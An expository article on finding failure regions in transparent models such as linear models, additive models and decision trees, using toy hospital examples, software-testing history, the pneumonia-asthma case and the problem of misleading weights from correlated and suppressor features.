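# Identifying failure regions in interpretable models such as decision trees and linear models

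## Failure regions and transparent models

A predictive model is a rule that uses measurements to guess something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a patient will fall ill. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to past cases. A model is transparent if its rule is short enough for a person to read in full. Linear models, which are lists of weights, and small decision trees, which are handfuls of if-then rules, can be read this way. A large neural network is opaque because even someone who can see every parameter has no way to follow how an input becomes an output.

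A model's mistakes tend to cluster in particular kinds of cases. A failure region is a describable set of inputs on which a model is wrong, or wrong much more often than elsewhere. Someone who can read a model's whole decision rule may be able to find such regions by inspection, before the model causes harm.

### Features, data and support

In a toy example with invented numbers, a hospital wants to predict which patients will have a serious cardiac event within a year. It records two measurements, called features, for each patient: age, from 20 to 95, and systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading), from 60 to 200. The input space is the set of all possible combinations of these values, here a rectangle with age on the horizontal axis and blood pressure on the vertical axis. Each patient is one point in it. The training data are the past patients whose outcomes the hospital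 knows.

Those patients do not fill the rectangle. There may be thousands of 60-year-olds with a pressure of 130 but no 25-year-olds with a pressure of 190, even though 25-year-olds and pressures of 190 both occur in the records. The part of the input space that contains training data is called the support. A fitted model also gives answers outside the support, because its formula covers the whole rectangle. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) write in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a key way predictive models cause harm is by giving grossly unexpected outputs on inputs that are poorly represented in the training data. One of their examples is a model trained on men that its developers want to use on women.

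### Three models on one problem

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant, which gives a score w·x + b. For the toy problem, let

score = 0.04 × age + 0.02 × pressure − 5

and let the model predict "high risk" when the score is above zero. Logistic regression passes the same score s through the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to get a probability, and a score of zero becomes a probability of one half. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Here it is the straight line pressure = 250 − 2 × age. A 50-year-old crosses it at a pressure of 150, a 70-year-old at 110.

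An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, describes the idea with a health check-up: a shape function turns each measurement into its own risk score, and the model sums the scores. (Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, such as age and blood pressure together.) Doctors worry about very low pressure as well as very high, so let the curve for pressure be a U with its bottom at 120:

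score = 0.04 × age + 0.001 × (pressure − 120)² − 3.6

The boundary is now a sideways parabola. At age 50, the model predicts high risk for pressures above 160 or below 80. At age 80, the limits are 140 and 100. They meet at age 90, so the model predicts high risk for everyone older, whatever their pressure.

A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time. Wei and colleagues write it as a list of boxes with one output each, since every leaf (an end point of the tree) is a set of conditions on single features. A tree of depth two applies two tests to each patient. Suppose it splits on age at 55, then on pressure at 160 for the younger patients and at 130 for the older:

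```
pressure
 200 +------------------+------------------+
     |    high risk     |                  |
 160 +------------------+    high risk     |
     |                  |                  |
 130 |    low risk      +------------------+
     |                  |    low risk      |
  60 +------------------+------------------+
     20                 55                95   age
```

The boundary is horizontal at 160 until age 55, where it drops vertically to 130 and becomes horizontal again. A patient's predicted class can therefore change on their 55th birthday even if nothing else does.

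### Two definitions of a failure region

If every input x has one right answer g(x), a model that predicts f(x) is wrong on the set of inputs where f(x) ≠ g(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this set the error region and define the model's risk as the probability that a randomly drawn input falls in it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a NASA study of machine learning in aircraft, expresses the same quantity as a sum, over the inputs the model gets wrong, of how often each occurs. Pai also points out that a model that has stopped learning is deterministic, so it will get the same inputs wrong every time.

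If real outcomes in the toy problem follow the additive rule exactly, the linear model and the tree share a failure region consisting of patients aged 70 to 80 with a pressure below 90. These patients are all at high risk, but both models classify them as low risk. This box is only part of the linear model's error region, which has curved edges and also includes some false alarms, such as an 80-year-old with a pressure of 120. But the box takes only one line to state, and a nurse could apply it.

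In medicine, a patient's features rarely determine the outcome. Two patients with the same age and blood pressure can have different outcomes, and a model that uses only those two features cannot be right about both. If r(x) is the true share of patients at x who have the event, a prediction of "low risk" is wrong with probability r(x), and a prediction of "high risk" is wrong with probability 1 − r(x). Under this second definition, a failure region is a describable set of inputs on which the expected error exceeds a stated level, such as 20%.

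Some of that error comes from the outcomes, whatever the model. If the model gives a probability p(x), the usual measure is the squared gap between p(x) and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), a statistical paper on comparing two such models, splits the average squared error into two parts. At a single input the split reads

expected squared error = r(x)(1 − r(x)) + (p(x) − r(x))²

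If half of the patients at some point have the event and the model predicts a probability of 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.25, and no model with the same two features could do better there. At another point, 30% have the event and the model predicts 0.1. The expected squared error is 0.21 + 0.04, which is also 0.25, but a better model would remove the 0.04. Both points would therefore fall on the same side of any cut-off on expected error. Anyone repairing the model needs to know the second term separately, which requires an estimate of r(x), the true event rate at x, that the model doesn't provide.

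Describing a failure region shows where a model is unreliable, which overall accuracy does not. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients fall in the box of elderly patients with low blood pressure, and the model is wrong about all 200 and about 100 of the other 9,800. Its accuracy is 97%, which doesn't reveal that it is likely to be wrong about a 75-year-old with a blood pressure of 85. A list of the 300 mistakes covers only patients whose outcomes are already known. The description applies to new patients, so the hospital can send those in the box to a doctor instead of relying on the model. It also suggests where to look for the cause. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which diagnoses the failures of large language models, similarly distinguishes single failure cases from a "failure mode", a structured subset of the failures on which the model fails consistently.

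### The term in software testing

Software engineers were using the term "failure region" decades ago. Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin (1991), in *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions*, credit the first description to Paul Ammann and John Knight of the University of Virginia. Ammann and Knight (1988) published the journal version as *Data diversity*, and a manuscript of it is an appendix to Knight's (1987) progress report to NASA, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*. In the manuscript, they call the regions of the input space that cause a program to fail "failure regions", and say that the volume, shape and distribution of these regions determine how likely the program is to fail.

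Ammann and Knight used programs from an earlier experiment, in which students had written 27 versions of a program that processed points on an imaginary radar track, and the experimenters had run each version on a million random inputs. To see the shape of a fault's failure region, they varied two inputs over a fine grid, held the rest fixed, and marked the grid points where the output was wrong. At that resolution the failure regions were solid, with no correct outputs inside their edges. Their sizes differed enormously. A grid step of 0.2 was enough to show one region, while another needed a step of 0.000001. Size mattered because they hoped to rescue a failing program by changing its input slightly and running it again, which works only if the change moves the input out of the region.

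Shimeall and colleagues derived the failure region by reading the program's source code. An input belongs to the region if the program reaches the faulty line, the line produces a wrong internal value, and that value carries through to the output. They stated regions as logical conditions because the sets are often too large to list. Their method is similar to reading a transparent model, but it starts from a fault that somebody has already found.

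Later work sorted the regions by shape. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) gives a short program for each of three patterns: block, strip and point. In the block example, the program applies the wrong formula whenever X and Y both lie between 0 and 10. In the strip example, the code tests Y ≤ 0 instead of Y ≤ 1, so it fails along the line Y = 1. Failures in the point pattern are scattered, but they can still have a one-line description, such as "both inputs are multiples of four". Several independent studies in the review found that failing inputs usually cluster, and the researchers who named the patterns expected blocks and strips to be more common than points. The same shapes occur in transparent models. A tree leaf with the wrong label is a block, and a slightly misplaced threshold gives a strip along the decision boundary.

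A short description of a failure region usually leaves out part of the region. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that starts from one failing input and steps outwards, halving the step whenever it overshoots, until it has found several failing inputs close to the region's edge. In the paper's motivating example, the region is a circle, approximated by a square that can be written as two inequalities. The square lies wholly inside the circle and covers about 64% of it. More points near the edge would give a closer fit but a longer description.

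Testers still work this way. In *Failure-Based Testing*, a keynote at a software-testing conference in May 2026, Tsong Yueh Chen argued for designing tests around the shapes and sizes of failure patterns, and cited a testing strategy from 1980 as an early example of this approach.

### Four sources of error

Unlike a program, which fails because someone wrote a faulty line, a fitted model can be wrong without containing a faulty line, and the repair it needs depends on why it is wrong.

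A model's form may be too simple for the relationship it has to fit. A straight boundary cannot follow a U-shaped risk, however many patients the data include. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, observe that linear models of a curved relationship typically fit well only in small parts of the input space. In Koike's tests on a standard data set of bicycle rentals, a linear model had a root mean square error of 141.9. An additive model with one curve per feature reduced it to 99.8, and adding terms for pairs of features reduced it to 49.4. Koike thinks one curve per feature falls short probably because features in these data interact strongly.

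A model may fail in a region because it has too little data there. If the records hold six patients with very low pressure, whether the tree gives them their own leaf depends on which six were sampled, and another sample would have produced a different tree. Chen and colleagues call the resulting error variance and distinguish it from bias, the error from a model form that does not fit, and from noise. For squared error, the three add up to the expected error. For plain right-or-wrong error, instability lowers the expected error where the typical fitted model is already wrong, because some of the alternative models get the case right. They also find that error falls with the number of training cases n roughly as αn^(−β) + δ. More data shrinks the first term but not δ, which consists of bias and noise.

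Even plentiful data may be misleading for a model's intended use. Suppose the hospital immediately treated every patient with very low blood pressure, and their recorded outcomes were good as a result. A model fitted to those records will rate low blood pressure as safe, which is dangerous if doctors use it to decide whom to treat. The model may also be used on a population with different risks. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, class such a change of domain as a systematic error, because more data from the original domain will not remove it. The remedy is new data from the right setting, recalibration, or knowledge of the subject.

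The remaining term, r(1 − r) above, is noise, usually called irreducible error. It is irreducible only for a given set of features. Chen and colleagues treat noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, and suggest looking for groups with high error as a guide to what to measure next. Haußmann and colleagues give the similar example of a die, whose roll is random only to someone who does not track its motion in detail. No extra measurement would help with radioactive decay, however. Noise is also easy to overestimate. *Position* (2025), a critique of current methods for estimating uncertainty, explains that when a model learns its own noise level from the data, its systematic mistakes inflate the estimate.

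The box of patients aged 70 to 80 with pressure below 90 could have come from any of these. The linear model misses them because of its form. The tree could have caught them with one more split at a pressure of 90, which would put everyone over 55 with a lower pressure in a high-risk leaf. But the records may have held too few such patients to justify that split. If the hospital's treatment policy hid the danger, the additive model would miss them too. And if half of such patients have an event, a new measurement might separate the two groups, but refitting any of the three models to age and pressure would not.

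## Why reading a model is not enough to call it wrong

In the toy problem, we could identify elderly patients with low blood pressure as the failure region because the example included the true rule. A real hospital has the model but not the true rule. Its staff can read the model to work out the prediction for any patient, but they need other information to judge whether that prediction is right.

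### The argument from outside standards

The argument has three premises:

1. A model's parameters, together with its form, fix its prediction f(x) for every input x.
2. An error at x is a mismatch between f(x) and the right answer g(x).
3. The parameters do not fix g(x).

It follows that nobody can establish an error from the parameters alone. This conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. With the same weights of 0.04 and 0.02, the linear model makes no errors in a town where outcomes follow the toy linear score exactly, but in a town where they follow the additive rule, it misses every patient in the box.

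A fitted model's parameters carry some information about the truth because they come from past outcomes, but very different truths can produce the same parameters. For a given set of patients, the weights of a logistic regression depend on the outcomes only through the number of events and, for each feature, the sum of its values among the patients who had an event. Suppose two hospitals each fit a model on blood pressure alone to four patients, with pressures of 80, 100, 140 and 160. In the first hospital the patients at 80 and 160 have events, and in the second those at 100 and 140 do. Both hospitals have two events, and the pressures of the patients who had them sum to 240, so both get the same model, with a weight of zero on pressure and a predicted probability of one half for everyone. A reader of the weights can't tell whether extreme pressures are dangerous, as in the first hospital,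 or moderate ones, as in the second.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that the usual measures of performance need only predictions and true labels. A reader can work out the predictions from the model, but the true labels have to come from outside it.

### What can serve as a standard

Labelled data, meaning inputs with known outcomes, are the most direct standard for judging a model, and using them doesn't require reading it. They show where the errors are and how large they are. But they give no evidence about combinations of inputs that the data don't include, such as a 25-year-old with a pressure of 190, and very little about groups with only a handful of patients. Their relevance also depends on which outcome somebody chose to record.

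An expert can judge predictions for inputs that no record covers. A doctor who reads the toy linear model will notice that the score keeps falling as pressure falls, and will know that a pressure of 70 is dangerous. Such knowledge usually shows whether a prediction is too high or too low, but not what it should be. The doctor can reject a predicted risk of 1% without knowing whether the right figure is 10% or 30%. Experts can also be mistaken, and may take a true pattern for an error because nobody expected it.

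A written requirement turns one piece of knowledge into a condition that a computer can check. For example, if it is true that "risk never falls with dose" and a model labels a patient high risk at 5 mg but low risk at 6 mg, at least one of the two labels is wrong, though the requirement alone isn't enough to tell which. A model that labels everyone low risk satisfies this requirement at every dose, however many high-risk patients it misses. A false requirement can also rule out good models. "Risk never falls with blood pressure" would rule out the additive model with its U-shaped curve, even though that model is exactly right in the toy problem.

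A trusted reference model gives an answer for every input, and where it disagrees with another model about a patient's class, one of the two is wrong. Wei and colleagues search for the input where such a disagreement is largest. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from the California wildfires of 2018. Google was using a proprietary model from BreezoMeter, which rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. People could see the mistake without reading BreezoMeter's model, although Rudin complains that its secrecy keeps everyone from learning the cause. Comparing two models does not expose faults they share. The toy linear model and the toy tree share a failure region, so a hospital that checked one against the other would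 find nothing wrong there.

### Faults that seem to need no standard

Some faults seem visible in the parameters alone. Suppose a model computes a patient's risk as 0.01 × age − 0.3. For a 20-year-old the result is −0.1, which a reader can reject without any patient records because a probability can't be negative.

The reader is still applying a requirement that a risk lie between 0 and 1. This requirement comes from what the output is supposed to mean, not from the formula. The toy linear score is also negative for many patients, and nobody would call that a fault, because the hospital only checks whether the score is above or below zero. Similarly, when a set of rules labels the same patient both high risk and low risk, the contradiction is a fault only if the designers meant each rule to hold by itself. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino,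 Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a system that allows such conflicts and settles them by a vote in which stronger rules count for more.

A reader can find some errors without any medical knowledge. If a model predicts a risk of −0.1 for a patient, the prediction is wrong by at least 0.1, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. But this check catches few errors, and a reader needs to know something about the world to find most of them. A logistic regression, for example, always passes the check and can still be badly wrong about every patient.

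### The pneumonia models

A pneumonia project from the 1990s shows how much outside knowledge it can take to call a model wrong. Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, using 9,847 patients to fit the models and the other 4,352 to test them. The records held 46 features, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died.

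One of the methods, the rule learner that Ambrosino and colleagues describe, generated rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk", and a second program then chose a subset of them. The researchers could set how heavily this program penalised the worst mistake, labelling a patient low risk who then died. When that penalty was 30 times the penalty for a false alarm, the chosen rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients low risk, and 15 of those died. That death rate of about 1% was the level the project's clinicians had asked for, so the rules met the target on labelled data.

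Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that on one of the project's datasets the system also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among the inputs but do not print this rule, so the evidence for it is the later account by Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his colleagues. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Outside hospital their risk would have been much higher. A doctor who relied on the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed admission.

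Ambrosino and colleagues had data only on hospital patients, and they had pointed out that using any model fitted to these data means assuming that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma, but a reader had to know how hospitals treat them to see this, and their treatment was neither in the rule nor among the 46 features.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues compare them with logistic regression by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients the networks led by only about 0.02. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had too. They could have fixed this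 by retraining the networks without the asthma patients or without the asthma feature, but they could not find out which similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have rated pregnancy as safe. The team judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing one weight.

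The decision reduced accuracy only slightly for these patients. Cooper and colleagues counted the deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive, and over the range they examined, the error rates of all eight models were within 1% of each other. In a follow-up, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper (2005) still argues for seeking the highest possible predictive performance.

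Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with an additive model, which had 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs. They compared it with a simpler additive model, logistic regression and two methods that combine many trees:

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many trees) | 0.846 |
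| LogitBoost (many trees) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, and the comparison leaves out neural networks, which would roughly match the best additive model if they kept their earlier 0.02 lead over logistic regression. But the additive model was readable, and in it asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the project had not recognised in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before anyone edits these terms.

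Interpreting other oddities in the curves took different knowledge. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120, and when the researchers checked the records they found no patients with a recorded value in that range. The database stored both normal and missing heart rates as 0. The curve for age dropped above 100. Caruana and colleagues think this is probably overfitting, since few patients were older than 95, but they also mention a rare group of people whose genes help them survive into old age, so a reader who notices the drop still cannot call it an error.

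An expert could correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the overall level of the predictions. Without the asthma term, the model treats a patient with asthma like an otherwise identical patient without it, which may still be too optimistic for someone about to be sent home. To redraw the term, the expert has to supply a figure for how much asthma raises the risk. In the talk *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises leaving suspect features in while fitting the model and editing their terms afterwards. If the modeller removed asthma before fitting, correlated features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect, where a reader would be less likely to notice it.

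The hospital records cannot confirm such a repair. Patients with asthma survived more often in those hospitals, so a model with the asthma pattern scores better on the test patients than one without it. Cooper and colleagues called for careful validation of any such model, preferably through randomised trials, and Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check theirs on data that included patients treated at home.

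### One model, two uses

In the same talk, Caruana calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for actuarial use. It would suit a health insurer, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

The two users need different quantities. Let h(x) be the death rate of patients with features x under the usual hospital care, and o(x) their death rate if doctors treat them at home. The insurer needs h, because its customers will receive the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone also needs o. Suppose, with invented figures, that patients with asthma die 5% of the time in hospital and 25% of the time at home. A model that predicts 0.05 for them has a squared error of 0 against h and 0.04 against o. Patients with asthma are therefore a failure region for the doctor but not for the insurer, although both use the same parameters.

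Each question still has a right answer, and the model's designers have to say which question they are asking. But the insurer's answer depends on what doctors do, so the model could become wrong for the insurer too. Lipton points out that if hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit, patients with asthma would receive less aggressive care, and the model's predictions for them would no longer be true.

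In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are statistically true in the data but wrong for the intended use. This is his impression from practice, not a count. One of his examples shows why more data of the same kind may not help. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions, its records contain no such patients who went without it. A model fitted to those records can't learn what would happen to a patient who didn't get aspirin, and testing it on the same records can't show that its prediction for that patient is wrong.

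### Whether transparency makes models safer

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for transparent models, and proposes that, for some of these decisions, no organisation should deploy an opaque model where a transparent one performs equally well. Rudin thinks this rule would often apply, because simple models tend to perform as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, draws on more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences is about as accurate. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

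Rudin's other main argument is that people improve the models they can read. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, because doing so exposed problems in the dataset and false assumptions about where the data came from.

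Lipton, writing two years before Rudin, disputes the idea that some kinds of model are readable by nature. A linear model with very many features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Caruana and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their additive method to hospital readmissions. The model had 4,456 terms, and instead of examining them all, they discussed the six most important terms for each of three patients.

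Even a readable weight can mislead an expert. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A doctor who knows that vaccines protect people might take a positive weight for an error. But the weight describes an association, not the vaccine's effect. If vaccinated people are more often old or frail and the model has no other information about that, the positive weight may make its predictions more accurate.

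Lipton also warns against giving up predictive power just to win doctors' trust, since the longer-term goal is better health care. How far this conflicts with Rudin's position depends on how much accuracy a transparent model sacrifices, which varies from case to case. Logistic regression trailed the neural networks by 0.09 on one pneumonia dataset, while the additive model closed the gap on the other. Rudin accepts that some applications might need an opaque model, but reports never having encountered a high-stakes decision that did.

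Readers can miss problems in an interpretable model. The pneumonia team had rules and a logistic regression to read in the 1990s, but still did not recognise the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease. Rudin therefore goes too far in one claim about a neural network for chest X-rays. Researchers found that the network was using the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of machine rather than the patient's condition, and Rudin writes that this would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model. Experiments are needed to measure how often readers catch such problems.

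*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) concludes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new settings. Developers could instead train on larger and more varied data, or remove misleading cues from the data they have. Grote doubts that either would be enough alone in medicine, where datasets are small and contain too many such cues. Grote conditionally defends building interpretable parts into otherwise complex models.

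Grote also considers the rival view that doctors should judge a model as they judge a drug, by evidence that it works, whether or not anyone understands why. A randomised trial could have exposed the asthma error without anyone reading a model, but it would have meant sending patients with asthma home. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising care to collect better data is usually unethical. The pneumonia team learned of the danger by reading the rule, before their planned clinical trial and without putting any patient at risk.

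## Linear and additive models: errors visible in coefficients and curves

In a linear model, raising a feature that has a positive weight raises the score by the same amount per unit for every patient, whatever their other features are. When a doctor knows that a weight misdescribes a feature's effect, the model must be wrong about some patients, and the weight often shows which ones.

### A single direction for each feature

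Suppose a hospital uses logistic regression to predict which emergency patients will need intensive care, and the only feature is body temperature T in degrees Celsius. The fitted log-odds (the score that logistic regression turns into a probability) are 1.5(T − 38.5). The model then gives these risks:

| Temperature | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40°C | 2.25 | 90% |
| 37°C | −2.25 | 9.5% |
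| 34°C | −6.75 | 0.1% |
| 32°C | −9.75 | 0.006% |

A patient at 34°C has hypothermia, a medical emergency, but the model rates this patient about 80 times safer than someone with a normal temperature. A doctor can find this failure region without patient records, because the positive weight means that predicted risk keeps falling as temperature drops, and the doctor knows that true risk starts to rise again somewhere below 37°C. The model also becomes more confident that the patient is safe as the temperature drops further and the danger grows.

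A fit like this is likely when most of the patients with abnormal temperatures have fevers, because the few cold patients barely affect the slope. If the records held as many cold patients as feverish ones, the weight would be close to zero and the model would predict a middling risk for everyone. A weight near zero is therefore also suspicious on a feature that doctors consider vital. In both cases, adding a term such as (T − 37)² would let the predicted risk rise at both high and low temperatures.

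### Effects that only add up

A linear model without product terms gives each feature the same effect in every patient. Suppose the risk of a bad reaction is 2% for patients who take neither or only one of two drugs, and 40% for those who take both. An analyst uses least squares to fit a constant and one weight per drug to four equal-sized groups, one for each combination of drugs.

The errors of a least-squares fit like this one sum to zero among each drug's users and among its non-users, so the fit reproduces the average risk in each group. Users of drug A have an average risk of (2 + 40)/2 = 21% and non-users 2%, which gives A a weight of 19 points. Drug B gets the same weight by symmetry. Half the patients take each drug, so each drug adds 9.5 points to the average prediction. The overall average risk is 11.5%, so the constant is 11.5 − 9.5 − 9.5 = −7.5.

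The errors depend on the sizes of the groups. Because they cancel among the users and non-users of each drug, the total error (group size times error per patient) has the same magnitude in all four groups, with alternating signs. The fitted values have no interaction, so the errors must absorb all of the true one, which is 40 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 38 points. For a group of size n, the size of the error is therefore

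38 × (1/n) ÷ (sum of 1/n over the four groups)

With equal groups that is 9.5 points everywhere. If 1,000 patients take neither drug, 100 take only A, 100 take only B and 10 take both, most of the error falls on those 10:

| Drugs taken | True risk | Fit with equal groups | Fit with unequal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | −7.5% | 1.7% |
| A only | 2% | 11.5% | 5.1% |
| B only | 2% | 11.5% | 5.1% |
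| Both | 40% | 30.5% | 8.6% |

The model has a weight for each drug but no term for the pair, so a pharmacist who knows that the drugs interact can identify the failure region from the model's form. When the groups are the same size, the model predicts almost six times the true risk for patients on only one drug. A hospital that intervenes when predicted risk is above 10% would raise false alarms about all of them, and one that intervenes above 35% would miss every patient on both drugs. When the groups differ in size, the model has a small average error, but its one large error is in the rarest combination.

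Logistic regression rules out impossible values such as −7.5%, and it adds effects in log-odds instead of percentages. In this example, that helps a great deal when the groups are equal in size, giving fitted risks of 0.2%, 3.8%, 3.8% and 38.2%. But with the unequal groups, it predicts a risk of about 12% for patients on both drugs, less than a third of the true risk. The interaction is weaker in log-odds but still present, and the small group has little influence on the fit.

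### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

An input can lie outside the support even if each of its values is ordinary, so checking every feature against its recorded range will miss it.

Statisticians measure how far an input lies from the training data by its leverage. If X is the table of training inputs, with a column of ones for the constant, the leverage of an input x is

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

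If the linear form is right and outcomes scatter around it with variance σ², the fitted value at x has variance σ²h(x), where h(x) is the leverage of x. For n training patients, h(x) = 1/n + D²/(n − 1). Here D is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the average patient, which allows for correlations between features.

Take body weight and waist measurement, and standardise both by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose their correlation is 0.95. For a patient with standardised values a and b,

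D² = (a² − 2 × 0.95ab + b²) / (1 − 0.95²)

A patient at (2, 2) is heavy with a large waist, and has a distance of (8 − 7.6)/0.0975, or about 4. A patient at (2, −2) is equally heavy but has a very small waist, and has a distance of (8 + 7.6)/0.0975 = 160. Both patients pass a range check, because every value is two standard deviations from its average. But if the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 13% of patients lie further out than (2, 2), and almost nobody lies as far out as (2, −2). Such a record may well be a mistake, such as a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

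With 1,000 training patients, the leverages are about 0.005 and 0.16, so the standard error of the prediction is 0.07σ for the first patient and 0.40σ for the second. Even 0.40σ may be too low, because it assumes that the relationship stays linear where nobody has observed it. High leverage marks a region where the data give little support to the prediction, though the prediction may still be correct. Anyone who has the training inputs can compute leverage without knowing the outcomes, but the weights alone are not enough because they don't contain the correlation.

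### When weights mislead

The size of a weight depends on its feature's units. In the first section's toy model, the weight on age is 0.04 and the weight on blood pressure is 0.02, but this doesn't make age twice as important. Ages span 75 years and pressures span 140 units, so age's contribution can vary by up to 3.0 and blood pressure's by up to 2.8. Measuring age in decades would change its weight to 0.4 without changing any prediction. To compare weights, a reader has to multiply each one by a realistic change in its feature.

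Correlated features cause a worse problem. Consider three models for the standardised weight and waist measurements:

| Weight on body weight | Weight on waist | Score at (2, 2) | Score at (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 8 |

For typical patients the two measurements are nearly equal and the three models nearly agree, so noisy outcomes may not be enough to choose between them. The correlation of 0.95 makes the standard error of each fitted weight about 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features. The weight of −1 on waist size partly offsets the large weight on body weight, but a doctor may take it to mean that the model treats a large waist as healthy. Changing it to zero would raise the score at (2, 2) from 4 to 6 and spoil the predictions for ordinary patients. The models differ much more at (2, −2), the high-leverage combination,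 where the data can't show which is right.

A linear model can also give a large weight to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome, as *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains. Suppose one sensor on the head records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first, (s + d) − d, recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though it records no brain signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature.

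In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel and 0.04 for the second. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92 but gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The sign of a weight is no more reliable than its size.

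They propose converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. For a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

a ∝ Σw

where w holds the weights and Σ the covariances between the features. In the heartbeat example, the second sensor's entry is zero if the heartbeat is independent of the brain signal. The pattern answers the surgeon's question about where the signal is.

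Someone looking for failure regions needs the original weights. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the activation pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. Very different weights, even ones that ignore whole areas of a brain image, can give similarly good predictions, so the pattern is an unreliable guide to which features a model uses. In the heartbeat example, the weight of −1 shows that the model depends on the second sensor, which the zero in the pattern would hide. If that sensor comes loose and reads zero, the model's output changes from s to s + d. The failure region is the set of inputs where the second reading no longer matches the disturbance in the first.

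*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose normal pressure is 100 + 0.5 × age and only the excess above normal matters. The right score is then pressure − 0.5 × age − 100. The negative weight on age corrects for the normal rise in pressure, though a reader might mistake it for an error because few diseases become rarer with age. An 80-year-old at 145 is only 5 above normal, while a 30-year-old at 135 is 20 above. Without the age term, the model would rank the older patient as sicker.

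*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such cases refute the view, widespread and held by Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. That conclusion is too strong if interpreting a model means working out what it will predict, because the weights still allow that. But the cases do show that a weight should not be read as a measure of how strongly a feature is related to the outcome. Reading curves this way is just as unsafe. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) finds that readers can wrongly credit suppressors in additive models too, and extends the activation pattern to these models.

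### Reading a shape function

An additive model can represent a risk that rises at both ends of the scale, so it can avoid the hypothermia error. Its curves can also contain details that a straight line would smooth over, some of which come from how the data were collected.

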